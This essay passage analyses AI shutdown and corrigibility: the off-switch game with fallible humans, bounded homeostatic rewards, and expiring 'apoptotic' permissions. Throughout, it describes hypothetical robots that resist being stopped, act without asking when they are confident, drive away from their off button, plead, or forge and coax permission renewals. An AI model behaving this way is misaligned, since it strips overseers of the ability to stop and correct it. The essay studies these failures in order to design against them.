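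The probabilities matter again once the person can stop a good action. Suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, and the person wrongly stops 10 per cent of good actions and wrongly allows 10 per cent of bad ones. Acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting 8.45, so the robot acts even without a bonus. If the person were rational, the robot would still wait unless the bonus exceeded 20. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the same point about the original game, that a robot has less reason to accept being switched off if it is too certain of what the person wants and knows the person is irrational.

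Fixed error rates are a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This person allows an action of value U with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, the person stops the +10 action about 12 per cent of the time and allows the −20 action about 2 per cent of the time, and the threshold is about 15.4.

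A designer could try to make the robot defer more by increasing its uncertainty. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is less valuable if it is more uncertain than the evidence justifies, and that the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. Their game also leaves out the burden of interrupting the person. If the robot is 95 per cent sure and the person is rational, waiting is worth 9.5 and acting at once 8.5, so waiting isn't worthwhile if that burden is greater than 1.

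### Giving the drive a limit

The extended game suggests keeping b small. The independent researcher Roland Pihlakas argues for goals that an agent can satisfy, rather than goals for which more is always better. His post *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* develops an idea he first published in 2017. In 2018, he proposed a project on whether people could interrupt and correct agents with satisfiable goals.

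*Research agenda for training aligned AIs* describes two kinds of reward that fit this approach. One has a set point, and the other has no upper limit but makes each additional unit worth less than the last. In both cases, an agent that has enough of one thing does better by turning to something else. In theory, such an agent would have little reason to pursue any single goal to an extreme.

The deficit-based reward described earlier shows how a set point limits b. In the game with a rational person, a robot at 60 per cent charge waits, because it would lose at most 16 points by being switched off. At 40 per cent charge it could lose up to 36 points, more than the 20 points of harm, so it may act without asking. The threshold is about 55 per cent charge. A robot like this becomes harder to stop as its battery runs down.

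The designer can fix this by scaling the reward down. Dividing the squared gap by 1,000 instead of 100 limits the value of an empty battery to 10 points, so the drive can never outweigh a harm of 20 points, whereas a bonus that keeps accumulating eventually could.

Limiting the reward for recharging weakens the drive. A robot that can gain at most 10 points by recharging will more often let its battery run out when it can gain more by working, and somebody will have to fetch it. A fixed low-battery rule that an operator can override would reduce this problem without adding to b.

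A set point also doesn't restrict how a robot reaches it, as with the robot that parks early at the only charger. An agent might even build a second agent with one unlimited goal, such as building a wall to protect the first agent's supplies. Pihlakas replies that the first agent remains responsible for whatever the second one does, and that a properly built helper would also recognise diminishing returns. The tenth metre of wall is worth less than the first, so building more eventually wastes resources. This reasonably describes a well-designed helper, but responsibility won't restrain the first agent unless its own goals include avoiding damage by its helper.

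*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024), a working paper revised in November 2025, introduces benchmarks for homeostatic goals, such as keeping food and water within limits. They place one or more agents with several objectives in gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of squares. They can show whether an agent keeps collecting something after it has enough. But an agent that keeps its food and water within limits might still resist a person who tries to switch it off, so good scores wouldn't establish that it is stoppable.

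### Permission that runs out

Roy Sterritt and Mike Hinchey proposed *apoptotic computing*, named after apoptosis, the process by which cells in the body destroy themselves when they are no longer needed. Such a program ends unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. An operator can stop it by no longer renewing the permission, without having to reach it or send it a command.

Expiring permission would stop the robot that drives away from its red button, wherever it was when the permission ran out. It would also make a robot's pleas less effective, because a person who hesitated for long enough would let the robot stop, instead of leaving it running as in the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues.

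The main drawback is that the robot also stops when nobody wants it to. Suppose a warehouse's radio network fails for more than a minute once a day, and for more than an hour once a year. If each permission lasts one minute, the robots stop every day. If it lasts an hour, they stop about once a year, but a robot that has stopped obeying commands could keep running for up to an hour after the operator decides to stop it. The warehouse would still need an emergency stop for urgent cases.

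Shutting down permanently after a long silence is a poor fit for a spacecraft like Cassini, which was programmed to try its spare radio parts when that happened. If it had shut down instead, a single broken receiver could have ended the mission.

Permission that expires doesn't remove a planner's reason to stay on. The coffee robot fails to deliver the coffee whether someone presses its switch or lets its permission lapse, so it could gain by forging a renewal or persuading someone to grant one. Digital signatures make renewals harder to forge, but persuasion is more difficult to prevent, particularly if the operator renews dozens of permissions a day and has stopped reading them. An owner might automate the renewals to save time, but then the robot would run until someone remembered to turn the automation off.

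The timer that limits the robot's permission to operate has to be somewhere the robot's software can't change it. When that permission expires, the robot must come to a controlled stop. A drone over a crowd, for example, still has to fly clear and land.
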